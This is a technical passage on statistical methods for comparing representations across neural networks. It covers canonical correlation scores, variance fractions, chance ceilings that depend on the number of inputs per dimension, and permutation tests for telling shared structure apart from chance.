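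This average has the same invariances as the count and also ignores variance. It does not show how the agreement is distributed across components. For example, five components with correlation 1 and five with correlation 0 average 0.5, and so do ten components with correlation 0.5. For a pair of networks, Kornblith and colleagues also use the mean of the squared canonical correlations, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second.

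Reporting only the first correlation can make networks look more alike than they are. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares directions related to behaviour across language models. It finds that nearly every pair shares one strongly correlated axis, but the mean correlation shows that other coordinates remain specific to a model or model family. The paper warns against calling a direction universal just because one CCA component can be made highly correlated.

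Researchers who want to cluster networks need a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C. Williams, Kunz and colleagues (2021) show in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* that the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation satisfies it. If A and B have a mean correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, each pair is 25.8 degrees apart. A and C are then at most 51.7 degrees apart, so their mean correlation is at least 0.62. One minus the mean correlation is not a proper distance, because in this example it could be 0.38 between A and C, although the two steps add up to only 0.2.

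### The fraction of variance

Testing the strong form of universality requires the fraction of each network's variance that lies along its shared variates. Let H_k be a matrix whose perpendicular, unit-length columns span network k's shared variates. Then

V_k = ‖H_kᵀX_k‖² / ‖X_k‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. V_k is the R² from regressing all of network k's neurons on its shared variates, and it ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by one constant doesn't change it, but stretching some directions does. Its blind spot is the number of directions, since a single shared direction with a very large variance can bring V_k close to 1.

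Regressing the activations on the shared signal and projecting them onto the readout weights sound like the same calculation but give different answers. In the layer from the previous section, the two neurons carry s + c and c, where s is shared with variance 1 and c is private with variance 9, so the total variance is 19. Regressing the neurons on s explains 1/19 of it, or 5.3 per cent. Projecting the activations onto the readout direction (1, −1), scaled to length 1, captures a variance of only 0.5, or 2.6 per cent. Researchers who report a variance fraction should therefore state which calculation they used.

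The variance fraction can differ between the networks being compared. Suppose network A has two uncorrelated signals of variance 1, and network B has the same two signals plus a private one of variance 8. All of A's variance is shared but only 20 per cent of B's, so A is contained in B but not the reverse. Averaging the two values gives 60 per cent, the same as for two networks that each share 60 per cent, so reporting one value per network is more informative.

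Williams and colleagues note the same asymmetry when one network's activations are regressed on another's. Kornblith and colleagues show that the R² of this regression is a mean of the squared canonical correlations, each weighted by the amount of the target network's variance along the corresponding variate. Comparing this R² with the unweighted mean therefore shows whether the shared directions carry much or little of the target network's variance.

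### Predicting one dimension at a time

Another approach gives every dimension of a network its own score. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, define the universality of dimension j in a target network as

U_j = median over networks m of r_{j,m},

where r_{j,m} is the correlation between the dimension's actual values and those predicted from network m. The dimensions are the target's principal components, which they fit on 72,128 images. They then use 872 other images to fit and test the predictions. They divide these images into five parts, fit a ridge regression on four, predict the fifth, and average the correlation over the five possible choices. The predictors are the activations of all sampled layers of network m joined together, so a high score doesn't show which layer carries the match.

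The scores are correlations and usually lie between 0 and 1, although a useless predictor can score slightly below 0 by chance. A score of 0.5 means that the prediction accounts for only about a quarter of the variance. Rotating the target network's activations doesn't change their principal components or the scores, but a general invertible map can change both. Applying an invertible map to the predictor network's activations wouldn't affect the scores if the regression were unregularised, but the ridge penalty makes the map's scale matter.

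Chen and Bonner label their main formula an average, but their methods specify a median, which they chose so that a few unusual networks would not determine the result. The score is therefore high only when most of the networks predict the dimension well. With 19 predictor networks, a dimension that ten predict perfectly and nine not at all has a median of 1 and a mean of 0.53. If nine predict it perfectly and ten not at all, the median falls to 0 and the mean to 0.47.

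The score also depends on the choice of dimensions. Suppose the networks share only the sum of two principal components that have been scaled to equal variance. Each component then scores 0.71, which looks like two partly shared dimensions, although there is one fully shared direction and one private one. MCCA avoids this problem by searching for the shared directions, while Chen and Bonner's method shows how sharing is spread over a fixed set of dimensions, with no threshold. A plain average of the scores, like the component count, ignores how much variance each dimension explains.

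### The overlap of two subspaces

If two analyses each produce a subspace of r dimensions, the principal angles between the subspaces measure their overlap. With perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of B₁ and B₂, the singular values of B₁ᵀB₂ are the cosines of these angles, and

overlap = (1/r) Σᵢ cos θᵢ.

The value is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. It is independent of the basis chosen within each subspace, but it doesn't account for how much variance lies along each direction. Like the mean canonical correlation, it is the same when half the directions are shared as when every direction is tilted by 60 degrees.

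*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses this score to compare how a model represents answers in two languages, with r = 8. Two subspaces overlap partly by chance, so the paper compares the score with those for random subspaces of the same rank and for subspaces from independently trained models. For random r-dimensional subspaces of a D-dimensional space, the mean squared cosine is r/D on average, so the overlap expected by chance grows with r. When D = 1,000, this average is 0.008 for r = 8 and 0.5 for r = 500.

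B₁ᵀB₂ only makes sense if both subspaces lie in the same space. Weights on the neurons of different networks lie in different spaces, so *Rewriting or Reweighting?* calls equality between such subspaces undefined. The score can still compare two estimates of the shared directions within the same network, such as estimates from different sets of inputs. It can also compare columns of values on matched inputs, in which case the cosines are canonical correlations.

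### The effective dimension

A subspace may formally have 100 dimensions and yet have nearly all its variance in three of them. The participation ratio accounts for this with a soft count:

PR = (Σᵢ vᵢ)² / Σᵢ vᵢ²,

where the vᵢ are the variances along the principal components. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, explain that D equal variances give exactly D, and that adding one tiny variance hardly changes the ratio, whereas the rank jumps to D + 1. The ratio is therefore never larger than the rank. Variances of 50, 30 and 20, for example, give 2.6.

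The participation ratio measures the effective dimension of what the networks share if the vᵢ are the variances of one network's activations after projection onto its shared variates. Using the full list of MCCA eigenvalues instead gives a misleading result. Suppose five networks share 10 signals exactly and each has 200 private ones. MCCA then gives 10 eigenvalues of 5, 1,000 of 1 and 40 of 0. Their participation ratio is 882, mostly because of the private signals.

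Rotating the data or scaling all of them by the same factor does not change the participation ratio, but a general invertible map can. The ratio does not measure how much of the network is shared, because multiplying all the shared variances by 0.01 leaves it unchanged. It also depends on the number of inputs and neurons, and on how the data are centred. The usual method, which MCCA uses, is to subtract each neuron's mean across inputs. Chun and colleagues distinguish this from subtracting each input's mean across neurons, which generally gives a different dimension.

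The term *effective rank* is defined differently across papers. Chun and colleagues use it for the number of effectively nonzero singular values, and the participation ratio is a soft version of that count. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* uses it for the number of eigenvalues above a threshold.

### An example with variances 90, 9 and 1

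Suppose three networks each have three neurons, whose activations are uncorrelated within a network and have variances of 90, 9 and 1. Each neuron is then a principal component. In one case, the third neuron carries the same signal in all three networks, and the other neurons carry signals unique to each network. In the other case, the first neuron carries the shared signal instead.

| Score | Only the third shared | Only the first shared |
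|---|---|---|
| Components with λ > 2, divided by d | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Mean inter-set correlation, K = 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Variance fraction of each network | 1% | 90% |
| Per-dimension prediction scores | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Projection-weighted CCA, each pair | 0.07 | 0.70 |
| Overlap of the two leading components, each pair | 0 | 1/2 |
| Participation ratio of the shared part | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, one third of the dimensions are shared, but they account for only 1 per cent of the variance. Both measures are correct, but the component count supports the weak form of universality for those dimensions, while the variance fraction contradicts the strong form.

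The projection-weighted score lies between the two because its weights grow with the standard deviation of each direction, not the variance. The overlap in the table is also the SVCCA score, because the two leading components explain exactly 99 per cent of the variance, so the usual cut-off discards the third. SVCCA therefore detects no sharing in the first case.

Williams and colleagues describe a partial whitening that makes this choice adjustable. It multiplies the centred activations by aI + (1 − a)(XᵀX)^(−1/2), where a runs from 0 to 1. At a = 0 the whitening is complete, and the similarity in the first case is 1/3. At a = 1 the activations are matched only by rotation and reflection, without whitening, and the similarity is 0.01.

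### How the choice of networks affects the score

Every score is specific to the group of networks analyzed. Adding a network to an MCCA adds one more projection matrix to the sum, which can raise each eigenvalue by up to 1 but never lower it. With a fixed threshold, the number of shared components therefore cannot decrease.

Near-copies of a network inflate the measured sharing the most. Suppose five networks have nothing in common, so every eigenvalue is 1. If we add a slightly retrained copy of one of them, network A, and each of A's signals has a correlation of 0.98 with its counterpart in the copy, then each signal produces an eigenvalue of 1.98. If A has 1,000 dimensions, a threshold of 1.5 now gives 1,000 shared components instead of none, although only A and its copy share them. A collection with many fine-tuned versions of one base model has the same problem on a larger scale, because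 signals specific to the base model appear to be widely shared.

Dividing by M − 1 removes only part of the dependence. The inter-set correlation of A's signals in this example is 0.98/5, or about 0.20, which correctly indicates limited sharing. But a signal common to five networks has an inter-set correlation of 1, and adding a sixth network that lacks it lowers this to 0.8, even though the first five share it as before. A sensible precaution is to include only one network per family, or to count families instead of networks.

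The meaning of *universal* also depends on the group of networks being compared. Chen and Bonner analyse separate sets of networks that differ in random seed, architecture or training task. Finding a dimension in 20 copies of one architecture with different seeds is weaker evidence of universality than finding one in 19 different architectures. Within each set, the networks learned from the same images, so the scores cannot show whether a dimension would still be shared if the training data differed. Chen and Bonner leave that question to further work, but report a preliminary test.

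### How the choice of inputs affects the score

Canonical correlations are computed across inputs, so a narrow set of inputs can hide a shared direction. If several image networks share a direction for colour but all the test images are grey, that direction has no variance and the analysis cannot detect it.

A narrow set of test images can also create shared directions. Suppose one network represents only the animal in a picture, cow or camel, and another represents only the background, grass or sand. Each animal and each background appears in half of the images. If animal and background are independent, the correlation between the networks is 0. If 90 per cent of the images show cows on grass or camels on sand, the correlation is 0.8. If all of them do, it is 1, even though the networks still represent different properties.

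Morcos and colleagues found a similar effect in trained networks. They trained some image classifiers on correct labels and others on a fixed set of random labels, which the networks could only memorise. On the training images, the final outputs of the memorising networks were nearly identical because all had learned the same labels. On test images, only the networks trained on correct labels still had similar outputs.

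Chen and Bonner also find shared dimensions among untrained networks, which they attribute to the statistics of natural images. A high score on natural images is therefore not by itself evidence that training made the networks alike.

A larger sample of the same kind of input doesn't solve this problem. In *SharedSAE*, the median correlation between models for latents active in at least two of them was 0.90 on a window of 300,000 text positions and 0.89 on 100,000. The median barely changed with sample size for that kind of text, but a different kind could still change it.

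### What a comparable score requires

Two papers that each report 60 shared dimensions may have measured very different things. To compare them, a reader needs to know:

- which networks and layers the analysis included, and which networks were related;
- what the inputs were, how many there were, and whether a row stood for a whole image, a position within it or a token;
- how the researchers centred, truncated and regularised the activations;
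- the exact formula, the threshold or number of components, and how many networks had to take part;
- whether the score came from the inputs used for fitting or from held-out ones, and what value shuffled data gave.

Even with these details, a single number can't be converted into a different kind of score. Publishing the full list of eigenvalues is more useful, along with each network's R² for every component and the fraction of its variance that the component explains. Other researchers could then apply a different threshold on λ, require more networks to share a component, or replace a count with a variance fraction, without running the networks again. Per-dimension predictions and subspace overlaps can't be computed from this list alone, because they depend on the activations or the directions.

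## How many inputs does a reliable estimate need?

With too few inputs, MCCA finds strong agreement between networks that have nothing in common. This spurious agreement depends on the ratio α = d/n, where d is the number of dimensions in a layer and n is the number of inputs, rather than on n alone. If the analysis first reduces each layer to its leading principal components, d is the number of components kept.

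### Fewer inputs than dimensions

Suppose two layers have 1,000 neurons each and the analysis uses 1,000 inputs. Unless some inputs are redundant, the neurons of either network can reproduce any list of 1,000 values exactly. Every canonical correlation is then 1, whatever the networks compute. In MCCA, every projection matrix P_k is the identity and every eigenvalue λ equals M. The same happens whenever n is at most d. (Subtracting the column means uses up one dimension, so strictly n − 1 replaces n here and in the formulas below.)

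Kornblith and colleagues proved that this failure affects every score s(X, Z) that stays the same when X is multiplied on the right by an invertible matrix. If the activation matrices X and Y have n rows, the same width d, and rank n, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every Z. Such a score therefore cannot distinguish a trained network's activations from a random matrix of the same size and rank. When d = n, the matrix A = X⁻¹Y is invertible and XA = Y, so s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z). When d is larger than n, adding d − n suitable rows to X and to Y makes both matrices square and invertible, and the same construction works.

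The theorem requires invariance in only one of the two arguments. Projection-weighted CCA therefore also fails if its second network has rank n, because the canonical correlations are all 1 and so is their weighted mean. Regressing any activations on a rank-n network also gives an R² of 1 on the inputs used for the fit.

Kornblith and colleagues point out that some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there were training examples. An invariant score could therefore need more inputs than the network was trained on. Scores that are invariant only to rotation and reflection avoid this problem. A rotation preserves the distances between inputs, so it can't turn one network's activations into another's unless those distances already match. These scores still have sampling errors. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and Harvey (2026) show in *Centered Kernel Distance* that centred kernel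 alignment, a popular score of this kind, has no unbiased estimator, although a related distance does.

### Subspaces that intersect by chance

Even with more inputs than dimensions, an estimate can be unreliable because the column spaces of unrelated networks can still share a direction. For example, two planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always share a line.

A d-dimensional subspace of n-dimensional space is the solution set of n − d linear equations. A column that lies in all M column spaces must satisfy M(n − d) equations, which leaves

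n − M(n − d) = Md − (M − 1)n

dimensions if the subspaces are in general position and this number is positive. Chance intersections of all M spaces therefore disappear only when n reaches Md/(M − 1). This is also the bound by Sørensen and colleagues from the section on MCCA, applied to networks with no common part.

For layers with 4,096 dimensions, the activation subspaces of two networks intersect by chance when n is below 8,192, and those of five networks when n is below 5,120. With 5,000 inputs, two unrelated networks have at least 3,192 canonical correlations of exactly 1, and five unrelated networks have 480 components with λ = 5.

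Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2026), in *High-dimensional canonical correlation analysis*, note that these perfect correlations appear whatever the true correlations are, so the largest correlations are useless in this range. The remaining correlations stay below 1 and may contain information, but how to extract it is an open question.

Adding networks lowers the number of inputs at which exact intersections across all of them disappear, but the spaces of smaller subsets can still intersect. With 6,000 inputs, no column lies in the spaces of all five networks, yet every pair still shares 2,192 dimensions by chance.

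### The chance ceiling for two networks

With more than 2d inputs, the correlations between two unrelated networks are no longer perfect, but they are still far from zero. Regressing a random column on d unrelated columns gives an R² of about d/n, which is 0.1 with ten inputs per dimension. CCA also optimizes the column being predicted, so its highest R² is much larger.

K. W. Wachter worked out the distribution of these chance correlations in 1980. Bao, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Canonical Correlation Coefficients of High-Dimensional Gaussian Vectors*, use his result as their starting point. When the dimensions and the number of inputs grow in proportion, the squared correlations of two unrelated data sets fill an interval with a fixed upper end. For ratios α₁ and α₂, this end is

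(√(α₁(1 − α₂)) + √(α₂(1 − α₁)))²,

provided that α₁ + α₂ is below 1. *Generic MANOVA limit theorems for products of projections* (2023) gives the same edge in expanded form. For equal widths it becomes

largest squared correlation → 4α(1 − α).

With ten inputs per dimension, the squared correlation is 0.36, so two unrelated networks have a first canonical correlation of about 0.60. When α is small, the correlation is close to 2√(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many inputs. Keeping it below 0.1 takes about 400 inputs per dimension, or 1.6 million inputs for layers with 4,096 dimensions.

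Averaging over all the components does not remove the effect. For equal widths, Wachter's distribution gives the chance correlations c the density

√(4α(1 − α) − c²) / (πα(1 − c²)), for c between 0 and 2√(α(1 − α)).

At α = 0.1, or ten inputs per dimension, the mean of this distribution is 0.27, so a mean canonical correlation of 0.27 between two networks is no evidence that they share anything.

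In their review, Bykhovskaya and Gorin simulated two independent data sets with 100 and 150 dimensions and 500 samples. Every true correlation is zero, but at these sizes the squared sample correlation can reach 0.75, a correlation of 0.86. They warn users of CCA not to infer dependence from large sample correlations alone.

The ceiling barely varies from sample to sample. *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (2008) shows that the random variation around it follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes the largest eigenvalues of many kinds of random matrix. The variation shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3). For d = 4,096 and n = 40,960, its standard deviation is about 0.001 on the squared scale. A squared correlation of 0.37 would be far outside the range expected by chance, but only if the inputs are independent.

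### The chance ceiling for many networks

For M networks, the chance eigenvalues come from a sum of M unrelated projection matrices. *Spectral Statistics of Sample Block Correlation Matrices* (Bao, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes their distribution using free probability, a theory of the eigenvalues of sums of large unrelated matrices. The distribution does not depend on the covariances within each network. The result also allows the total number of dimensions to exceed n, as does an earlier independence test for several data sets in *Test of Independence for High-dimensional Random Vectors Based on Block Correlation Matrices* (Bao, 2014).

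The upper edge for M equal widths has a simple formula. The following is an original derivation from the equations of the 2022 paper, not a result quoted from it. A projection onto d of n dimensions has a fraction α of its eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The average of 1/(ω − x) over its eigenvalues x is therefore α/(ω − 1) + (1 − α)/ω, and the reciprocal of this average is

F(ω) = ω(ω − 1)/(ω − 1 + α).

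Free probability links a point z on the eigenvalue axis of the sum to an auxiliary variable ω by

Mω − z = (M − 1)F(ω).

Substituting t = ω − 1 + α and solving for z gives

z = 1 + (M − 2)α + t + (M − 1)α(1 − α)/t.

Points z above all the eigenvalues correspond to real, positive values of t. As z decreases, t also decreases until z reaches its minimum, and below this minimum t becomes complex, which marks the region where eigenvalues lie. The minimum is at t = √((M − 1)α(1 − α)), so

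largest chance λ → 1 + (M − 2)α + 2√((M − 1)α(1 − α)).

For M = 2, the formula gives λ = 1 + 2√(α(1 − α)). Since λ = 1 + ρ for two networks, this agrees with the squared correlation of 4α(1 − α). The ceiling reaches its maximum of M exactly when Md = (M − 1)n, where exact intersections begin. With very many narrow networks and a total width of y = Md/n, the formula approaches (1 + √y)², the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law. Bao and colleagues prove that this law is the limiting distribution of all the eigenvalues in that setting. Taking its edge as the limit of the largest eigenvalue assumes that no eigenvalue lies beyond it, which the 2017 paper states for two networks.

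Converting λ to the inter-set correlation (λ − 1)/(M − 1) gives these ceilings:

| Inputs per dimension | M = 2 | M = 5 | M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.875 | 0.778 |
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.550 | 0.444 |
| 10 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.289 |
| 50 | 0.280 | 0.155 | 0.111 |
| 100 | 0.199 | 0.107 | 0.075 |

The ceiling falls as the number of networks M grows, because a chance match with one network rarely matches the others as well. It approaches α rather than zero, because each network predicts any unrelated column with an R² of about α.

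Measured in λ, the ceiling rises with M. At ten inputs per dimension, it is 1.6 for two networks, 2.5 for five and 3.6 for ten. A threshold of λ > 2 would therefore exclude all chance components for two networks but not for ten. With 4,096 dimensions and the 6,000 inputs from the earlier example, the ceiling for five networks is 4.91, almost the maximum of 5.

### Weak signals and inflated correlations

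A small sample also distorts the correlations of directions that networks do share. Bao and colleagues, in the 2017 paper, study two data sets that share a fixed number of signals while their dimensions grow with n. For equal widths, a signal with true correlation ρ stands out from chance only if

ρ² > α/(1 − α).

At α = 0.1 this threshold is 1/9, so a signal whose correlation is below one third is invisible in the largest sample correlations, which stay at the ceiling as if the data sets were unrelated. Above the threshold, the sample correlation tends to

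ρ̂ = (1 − α)ρ + α/ρ,

which is always larger than ρ if ρ is below 1. For ρ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, it is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65.

They illustrate the result with 1,000 simulations of data sets with 500 and 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 samples. In theory, true squared correlations of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 should appear as about 0.66, 0.60 and 0.54. A fourth, at 0.16, is just below the threshold of 0.17 and should appear as 0.50, the upper limit of what chance alone produces. The observed values are therefore much closer together than the true ones, and the weakest looks substantial although it is no higher than chance.

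This proof assumes Gaussian data, but activations may not be Gaussian. Ma and Yang (2022), in *Sample canonical correlation coefficients of high-dimensional random vectors with finite rank correlations*, prove the same threshold and bias for a broad class of distributions. The main condition is a finite fourth moment. Their results also cover signals close to the threshold and groups of signals with nearly equal correlations.

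The bias can be undone when a sample correlation is clearly above the ceiling. Bykhovskaya and Gorin recommend solving the formula for the true correlation, which for equal widths gives

ρ = (ρ̂ + √(ρ̂² − 4α(1 − α))) / (2(1 − α)).

An observed 0.65 at α = 0.1 thus becomes (0.65 + 0.25)/1.8 = 0.5. The square root changes steeply close to the ceiling, so a small error in ρ̂ causes a large error in the estimate of ρ.

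These formulas assume that the networks share few signals relative to their number of dimensions, which may not be true of similar networks. Suppose two networks have 1,000 dimensions each, share 500 of them perfectly, and are compared on 10,000 inputs. The other 500 dimensions of each network then behave like two unrelated sets in a space of 9,500 dimensions, which lowers the chance ceiling from 0.60 to 0.45. A correlation of 0.5 among these remaining dimensions would be above chance, even though it is below the 0.60 ceiling for two wholly unrelated networks.

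### Errors in the estimated directions

Even when a shared signal is detectable, CCA does not recover its direction exactly. Bykhovskaya and Gorin calculated the angle θ between the true canonical variate and the estimated one on the fitted inputs. For equal widths, their formula becomes

sin²θ = α(1 − α)(1 − ρ²) / ((1 − α)²ρ² − α²).

This angle does not shrink when d and n grow in proportion. At α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, it is about 36 degrees whether the layer has 100 dimensions and 1,000 inputs or 10,000 dimensions and 100,000 inputs. The estimate lies on a cone around the true variate, at a position that changes from sample to sample. Bykhovskaya and Gorin expect the angle to approach 90 degrees below the detection threshold, but they have not proved it.

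The formula predicts the angle between variates instead of weights because changing a neuron's units changes the angle between two lists of weights. In a simulation with 1,000 and 1,500 dimensions, 8,000 samples and a true correlation of 0.7, it predicts angles of 25.2 and 28.4 degrees. The simulated angles were 25.4 and 29.6 degrees, although the noise was uniform instead of Gaussian.

For a given network, d is fixed, so more inputs reduce the error. For ρ = 0.5, the angle falls from 36 degrees at ten inputs per dimension to 10 degrees at 100 and 3 degrees at 1,000. In their review, Bykhovskaya and Gorin prove that the angle tends to zero as inputs are added and the dimensions stay fixed, if the signal's correlation is not 0 or 1 and differs from that of every other signal.

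The error matters most when researchers interpret a single direction, for example by looking at the inputs that produce its highest values. At an angle of 36 degrees, the estimated variate has a correlation of 0.81 with the true one, so the true variate accounts for about 65 per cent of its variance. The rest comes from other activity in the same network. Some of the inputs with the highest values may have little to do with the shared signal, and a description based on them could be wrong even though the networks do share a signal.

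Reporting a subspace instead of single directions avoids mixing signals with similar correlations, but it does not remove the error just described. That error also tilts the estimated directions out of the true shared subspace and towards the network's private activity.

### Tokens from the same document

In all these results, the sample size is the number of independent inputs. Tokens from the same document are not independent, because they share a topic, author and language, and each token's activation also depends on the preceding text. Positions within one image and neighbouring frames of a video are not independent either.

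In the simplest case, copying every input ten times multiplies n by ten but leaves all the canonical correlations unchanged, so the copies add no information. Rows also repeat at the embedding layer of a language model, where each vocabulary item has a fixed vector. If position information is added separately, every occurrence of an item gives the same row, so the number of distinct rows can't exceed the vocabulary size.

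For partly related tokens, we can calculate the loss for one pair of fixed directions. Suppose that the inputs are documents of T tokens each and that two unrelated networks each contribute one direction. Let a and b be the correlations, in the two networks, between the values of different tokens from the same document. The variance of the sample correlation between the directions is then approximately (1 + (T − 1)ab)/n instead of 1/n, so the effective number of inputs is

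n_eff = n / (1 + (T − 1)ab).

With 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, the one million tokens are equivalent to about 91,000 independent inputs when a = b = 0.1, and to only 11,000 when a = b = 0.3. Even a weak dependence has a large effect because each token is related to the 999 others in its document.

No single effective number of inputs fits a whole layer, because some directions change from word to word while others barely change within a document. CCA searches over all directions and can pick those with the fewest independent values. Suppose that two unrelated networks have 4,096 dimensions each and that 30 per cent of the variance in every direction is constant within a document. With only 1,000 documents, there are enough dimensions to find weights that give each document the same value in both networks. These weights also pick up token-level variation, which is unrelated between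 the networks. With the smallest such weights, this variation makes up about 43 per cent of the variance of each column, and the two columns still have a correlation of about 0.57. If the million tokens were independent, the chance ceiling would be only 0.13.

The theory assumes independent samples, and Bykhovskaya and Gorin state in their review that this assumption can be relaxed only slightly. They extend their results to samples that are correlated in the signal or in the noise, but not in both. Activations on running text are likely to have both kinds of correlation.

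Sampling a few tokens from each of many documents is therefore better than using every token from a few documents. Papers should report the number of documents along with the number of tokens. The tests for chance agreement in the next section also need to treat each document as a unit, since they would otherwise count neighbouring tokens as separate evidence.

### Plotting the score against the number of inputs

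A practical check is to repeat the analysis with increasing numbers of inputs and plot the score twice, once on the fitted inputs and once on held-out ones. For the first canonical correlation of two networks with a single shared signal, the formulas predict the following values on fitted inputs:

| Inputs per dimension | Nothing shared | One signal with ρ = 0.5 | Angle of the estimated variate |
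|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | not identifiable |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | not identifiable |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 36° |
| 20 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 24° |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 14° |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 10° |

The fitted curve stays at 1 up to 2d inputs and then falls. With a real signal it levels off at ρ, and without one it keeps falling towards zero. The two cases separate only above five inputs per dimension, where the signal crosses the detection threshold. A flat curve at the left edge of the plot shows only that n is too small, even though it can look stable.

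The held-out curve approaches the true first correlation, ρ, from below. With few inputs, the fitted directions are almost random, so their correlation on new inputs is close to zero. It rises as the directions improve, but apart from sampling noise it can't exceed ρ, because no pair of directions has a higher true correlation. For unrelated networks, it stays near zero at every n. ρ therefore lies between the two curves, and a large gap between them means that the analysis needs more inputs.

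When n is too small for the curves to meet, a different horizontal axis can help. For two networks of equal width, the formula for the inflated correlation can be written as

ρ̂ = ρ + α(1/ρ − ρ),

which is a straight line in α = d/n. Plotting the fitted correlation against d/n and extending the line to zero therefore gives an estimate of ρ. The points must lie above the detection threshold, and the inputs must be independent. If the inputs are tokens, it is better to increase n by adding new documents than by adding tokens from the same ones, because a curve can level off simply because the additional tokens bring little new information.

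## How is real sharing told apart from chance?

The formulas in the previous section give the chance ceiling only when the inputs are independent and the analysis uses no truncation or ridge. These conditions rarely hold for activations. Researchers can break the correspondence between the networks' rows, rerun the same analysis and measure how much agreement remains.

### Shuffling the inputs

A permutation test shuffles the n rows of each network's data separately, so that row i holds network A's response to one image and network B's response to another. Any agreement between the networks is then accidental. Refitting MCCA a few hundred times, with a new shuffle each time, gives the eigenvalues expected by chance. A component counts as shared if its real eigenvalue exceeds, for example, 95 per cent of the shuffled ones.

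Shuffling changes the order of a network's rows but not their values, so each network's covariance matrix stays the same. Whitening, truncation and ridge scaling therefore need to happen only once, and each repetition only reorders the whitened rows and recomputes the singular values. The resulting threshold also suits skewed or heavy-tailed activations.

*Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* applies this test to layers 38 to 79 of Llama-3.1 70B, comparing each real eigenvalue with the eigenvalues of the same rank from 500 shuffles. On this test, 1,180 of the 8,192 dimensions are shared. Some agreement between layers is certain, however, because each layer adds its output to the previous layer's activations.

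The count is hard to interpret, partly because the inputs, which come from a database of 1,854 concepts, are fewer than the dimensions of any of the six models tested. Without a ridge term, real and shuffled eigenvalues would therefore all be equal, and no component would pass. This makes the count depend on the ridge constant, which the paper sets to 0.01.

Comparing real and shuffled eigenvalues rank by rank can also inflate the count of shared components. In the previous section's example, two networks with 1,000 dimensions each share 500 of them perfectly, and there are 10,000 inputs. In the real data, the 501st correlation is the largest one due to chance, at about 0.45. In shuffled data, all 1,000 correlations are due to chance, so the 501st falls in the middle and is only about 0.26. The 501st component and nearly all those after it are therefore counted as shared, which gives almost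 1,000 shared components instead of 500.

A safer rule is to compare every real eigenvalue with the largest shuffled one. In this example, that sets the threshold at a correlation of 0.60, and exactly 500 components pass. If the networks share nothing, the probability that any component passes is at most 5 per cent. But the rule would miss a real correlation of 0.5. Removing the accepted components and shuffling what remains would lower the threshold to about 0.45.

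### Some networks or all of them

The permutation null hypothesis is that no network is related to any other, so a single related pair makes it false. With five networks and 100 inputs per dimension, the chance ceiling is λ = 1.43. A signal that only networks A and B carry has a λ of about 2, well above this ceiling, even though the other three networks lack it.

Shuffling one network at a time tests whether that network takes part in a shared component. The test for network C starts by fitting MCCA to the other four networks, with their rows matched, and taking the consensus column for the component in question. Regressing this column on C's activations gives the real R². Repeating the regression a few hundred times, with C's rows reshuffled each time, gives the R² values expected by chance. Because the column comes from a fit without C, the chance R² is only about d/n, where d is the number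 of activation dimensions in C and n is the number of rows. C counts as taking part in the component if its real R² exceeds 95 per cent of the shuffled values.

The component counts as common to all five networks only if every network passes. This requirement needs no correction for multiple tests, because a network that does not take part has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. Even if all five pass, they may not share a single signal. In the earlier example, where B carries the sum of two unrelated variables from A and C, all three networks pass because each is related to at least one other, but A and C have nothing in common.

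### Shuffling whole documents

Permutation tests require exchangeable rows, meaning that every pairing of the rows is equally likely when there is no real relationship. Tokens from the same document violate this condition. For grouped data, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) recommends restricted permutations, which reorder either whole groups or only the rows within each group.

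For text, the first option means cutting all documents to the same length and shuffling whole documents, keeping the tokens within each in order. In the previous section's example with 1,000 documents, two unrelated networks had a correlation of about 0.57. Shuffling individual tokens would break up the documents and give a threshold near 0.13, so 0.57 would look like strong evidence of sharing. Shuffling whole documents preserves the dependence between tokens in the same document, so the shuffled correlations are about as high as the real one.

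Shuffling tokens within each document tests a narrower claim. Each row still comes from the same document in both networks, so agreement about the document's topic or language remains after the shuffle. Only agreement about individual tokens can exceed the threshold.

Shuffling whole documents leaves token positions aligned, since the first token of one document is still paired with the first token of another. If all the networks have a direction that encodes position, that direction keeps its high eigenvalue in the shuffled data and raises the threshold for every other component. Subtracting the mean activation at each position beforehand avoids this.

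### Testing on new inputs

Held-out correlation controls for chance agreement without a threshold from shuffled data. The method splits the inputs into two halves, keeping each document in one half, and estimates the means, whitening and directions on the first half. It then applies them unchanged to the second half and correlates the resulting variates. Chance correlations in the first half do not recur in the second, so the held-out correlation between unrelated networks averages zero. With 5,000 independent held-out inputs, its standard deviation is about 0.014.

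The fitted score overestimates the true correlation, but the held-out score underestimates it, because the private activity in the fitted directions is noise on new inputs. Suppose two networks share a signal with a true correlation of 0.5, and each network's estimated variate has a correlation of 0.8 with the true one on new inputs. The rest of each estimated variate is unrelated to the other network, so the held-out correlation is about 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32.

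Splitting the data in half makes shared signals harder to detect. With ten inputs per dimension, each half has only five, and a signal with ρ = 0.5 is no longer detectable. A held-out correlation near zero is therefore weak evidence against sharing unless the fitting half is large. Fitting on nine tenths of the inputs, scoring on the remaining tenth, and rotating which tenth is held out makes weak signals easier to detect than splitting in half does.

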